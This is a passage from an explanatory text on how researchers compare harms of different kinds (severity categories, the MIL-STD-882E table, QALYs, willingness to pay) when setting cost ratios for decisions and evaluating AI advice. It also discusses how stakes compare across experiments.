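Converting payments into time does not make represented stakes comparable. A missed stroke, a broken contract and a wrongly refused loan have no common unit, but a researcher who wants a cost ratio must often compare harms this different.

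The simplest method is to sort harms into categories. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) uses three levels of risk. Low-risk tasks have minimal, easily reversible bad outcomes, intermediate-risk tasks have moderate consequences, and high-risk tasks have serious implications for safety. These levels are easy to apply to extreme cases but harder to apply to cases in between, because "sensitive information" appears in the descriptions of both the intermediate and high levels.

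The US Department of Defense's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has more precise categories. Each category has descriptions of injury, environmental damage and monetary loss, and a harm belongs in the category if it meets any one of them. The table leaves out the environmental descriptions.

| Category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
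| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3. Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | No lost working day | Less than $100,000 |

Sorting harms into severity categories makes it possible to say that a death is worse than a broken wrist without putting a price on either. But by this standard, a single death, a thousand deaths and the loss of $10 million are all catastrophic. Nearly all the harms in a study of consumer loans would be negligible, although losing $20,000 can ruin a family.

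The categories are also only ordered, so arithmetic with them is meaningless. Suppose one AI system makes two marginal errors, while another makes one negligible and one critical error. With 1 for negligible, 2 for marginal and 3 for critical, both systems average 2. But any rising numbers respect the order equally well:

| Numbers for negligible, marginal, critical | Two marginal errors | One negligible, one critical | Worse on average |
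|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1, 10, 100 | 10 | 50.5 | The second system |
| 1, 8, 9 | 8 | 5 | The first system |

Multiplying a severity category's number by a probability gives a score that depends on numbers nobody measured. If a catastrophe counts as 4 and a marginal harm as 2, a 1% chance of a catastrophe scores 0.04, less than the 0.06 for a 3% chance of a marginal harm. If the lowest category counts as 1 and each category is ten times as bad as the one below, the scores are 10 and 0.3. The military standard instead uses a table that assigns a level of risk to each combination of severity and probability.

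For the same reason, categories don't determine a cost ratio. If a miss is rated critical and a false alarm marginal, the miss is worse, so c is below 0.5, but it could be 0.4 or 0.001. A patient with a 10% chance of an emergency should stay at home if c is 0.4 but go to hospital if it is 0.001.

Some comparisons between systems require only that the harm categories be ranked by severity. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, system A makes 1 critical, 3 marginal and 10 negligible errors, and system B makes 2, 5 and 8. A has fewer critical errors (1 against 2), fewer that are at least marginal (4 against 7) and fewer overall (14 against 15). A therefore does less harm under any positive weights that are higher for worse harms. If A had more critical errors but fewer in total, the ranking alone would not show which system did less harm.

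Stakes recorded in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) can be used in arithmetic. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half that quality. Take a young patient who would lose 60 QALYs by dying, and suppose, for illustration, that staying at home with an emergency kills one in ten such patients. A miss, where she has an emergency but stays at home, then loses 6 QALYs on average. If a needless night in hospital means one day at half quality, a false alarm loses half a day, or 0.0014 QALYs. The ratio of the second loss to the first is about 0.00023, so she should go to hospital if the chance of an emergency exceeds about one in 4,400.

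That threshold is far too low, partly because QALYs leave out everything except health. Suppose the needless night also costs the hospital £400, and the health service is willing to spend £20,000 to gain one QALY. The £400 is then worth 0.02 QALYs, and including it raises the threshold almost sixteenfold, to about one in 280. QALYs also give less weight to saving older people, who have fewer years to lose, and they can't measure a breach of contract.

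Willingness to pay can measure both health and contract stakes in money. If 10,000 people would each pay £100 to lower their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. A company can value a lawsuit in pounds too. But rich people can pay more to avoid the same harm, so adding up payments gives an injury to a student in Nairobi less weight than the same injury to a banker in London. People's answers also depend on how a researcher asks, and many refuse to put a price on a life.

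Researchers should first describe each harm directly, for example as "one missed stroke, permanent disability likely". They can then add a figure in a common unit, with the conversion method, source and plausible range. A reader who rejects the conversion can still use the description.

### What readers can and cannot compare

Stakes can be compared most clearly between two versions of the same study whose records differ in only one field. The consultant study comes close to this because only the described outcome changed, although students may also have come to doubt the program's success rate. The six services in the earlier experiment by Filiz and colleagues differ in several fields.

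Readers can also compare the size of payments across studies. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer was larger in the 50-cent mazes than in the film questions, both in cash and relative to working time. But readers can't tell which payment changed behaviour more, because the maze study measured how often people accepted wrong advice and the film studies mainly measured how often people declined. Publishing how many times each participant accepted or rejected right and wrong advice would partly solve this.

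The film studies and AA-Omniscience share a threshold of 50%, although the former involve people and money and the latter involves models and points. A researcher could therefore measure how often people in the film studies, and models in AA-Omniscience, answer when they are less than 50% sure. The comparison would be fair only if the model knew the scoring rule, as the participants knew theirs. It would not show that errors matter equally in the two tests, because doubling every gain and loss does not change the threshold.

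The record doesn't show how a described loss compares with a loss of actual money. Nobody knows whether the collapse of an imaginary company matters more or less to a student than 50 cents. A researcher could find out for one task by giving some participants the grave description and others bonuses of different sizes, then finding the bonus that changes behaviour as much as the description does. The matching bonus might differ for other tasks or people, and no bonus would match if the description and the bonuses changed behaviour in opposite directions. That could well happen with the consultant, since a larger bonus gives students more reason to choose the program, while the grave description seems to have made some of them choose the man.
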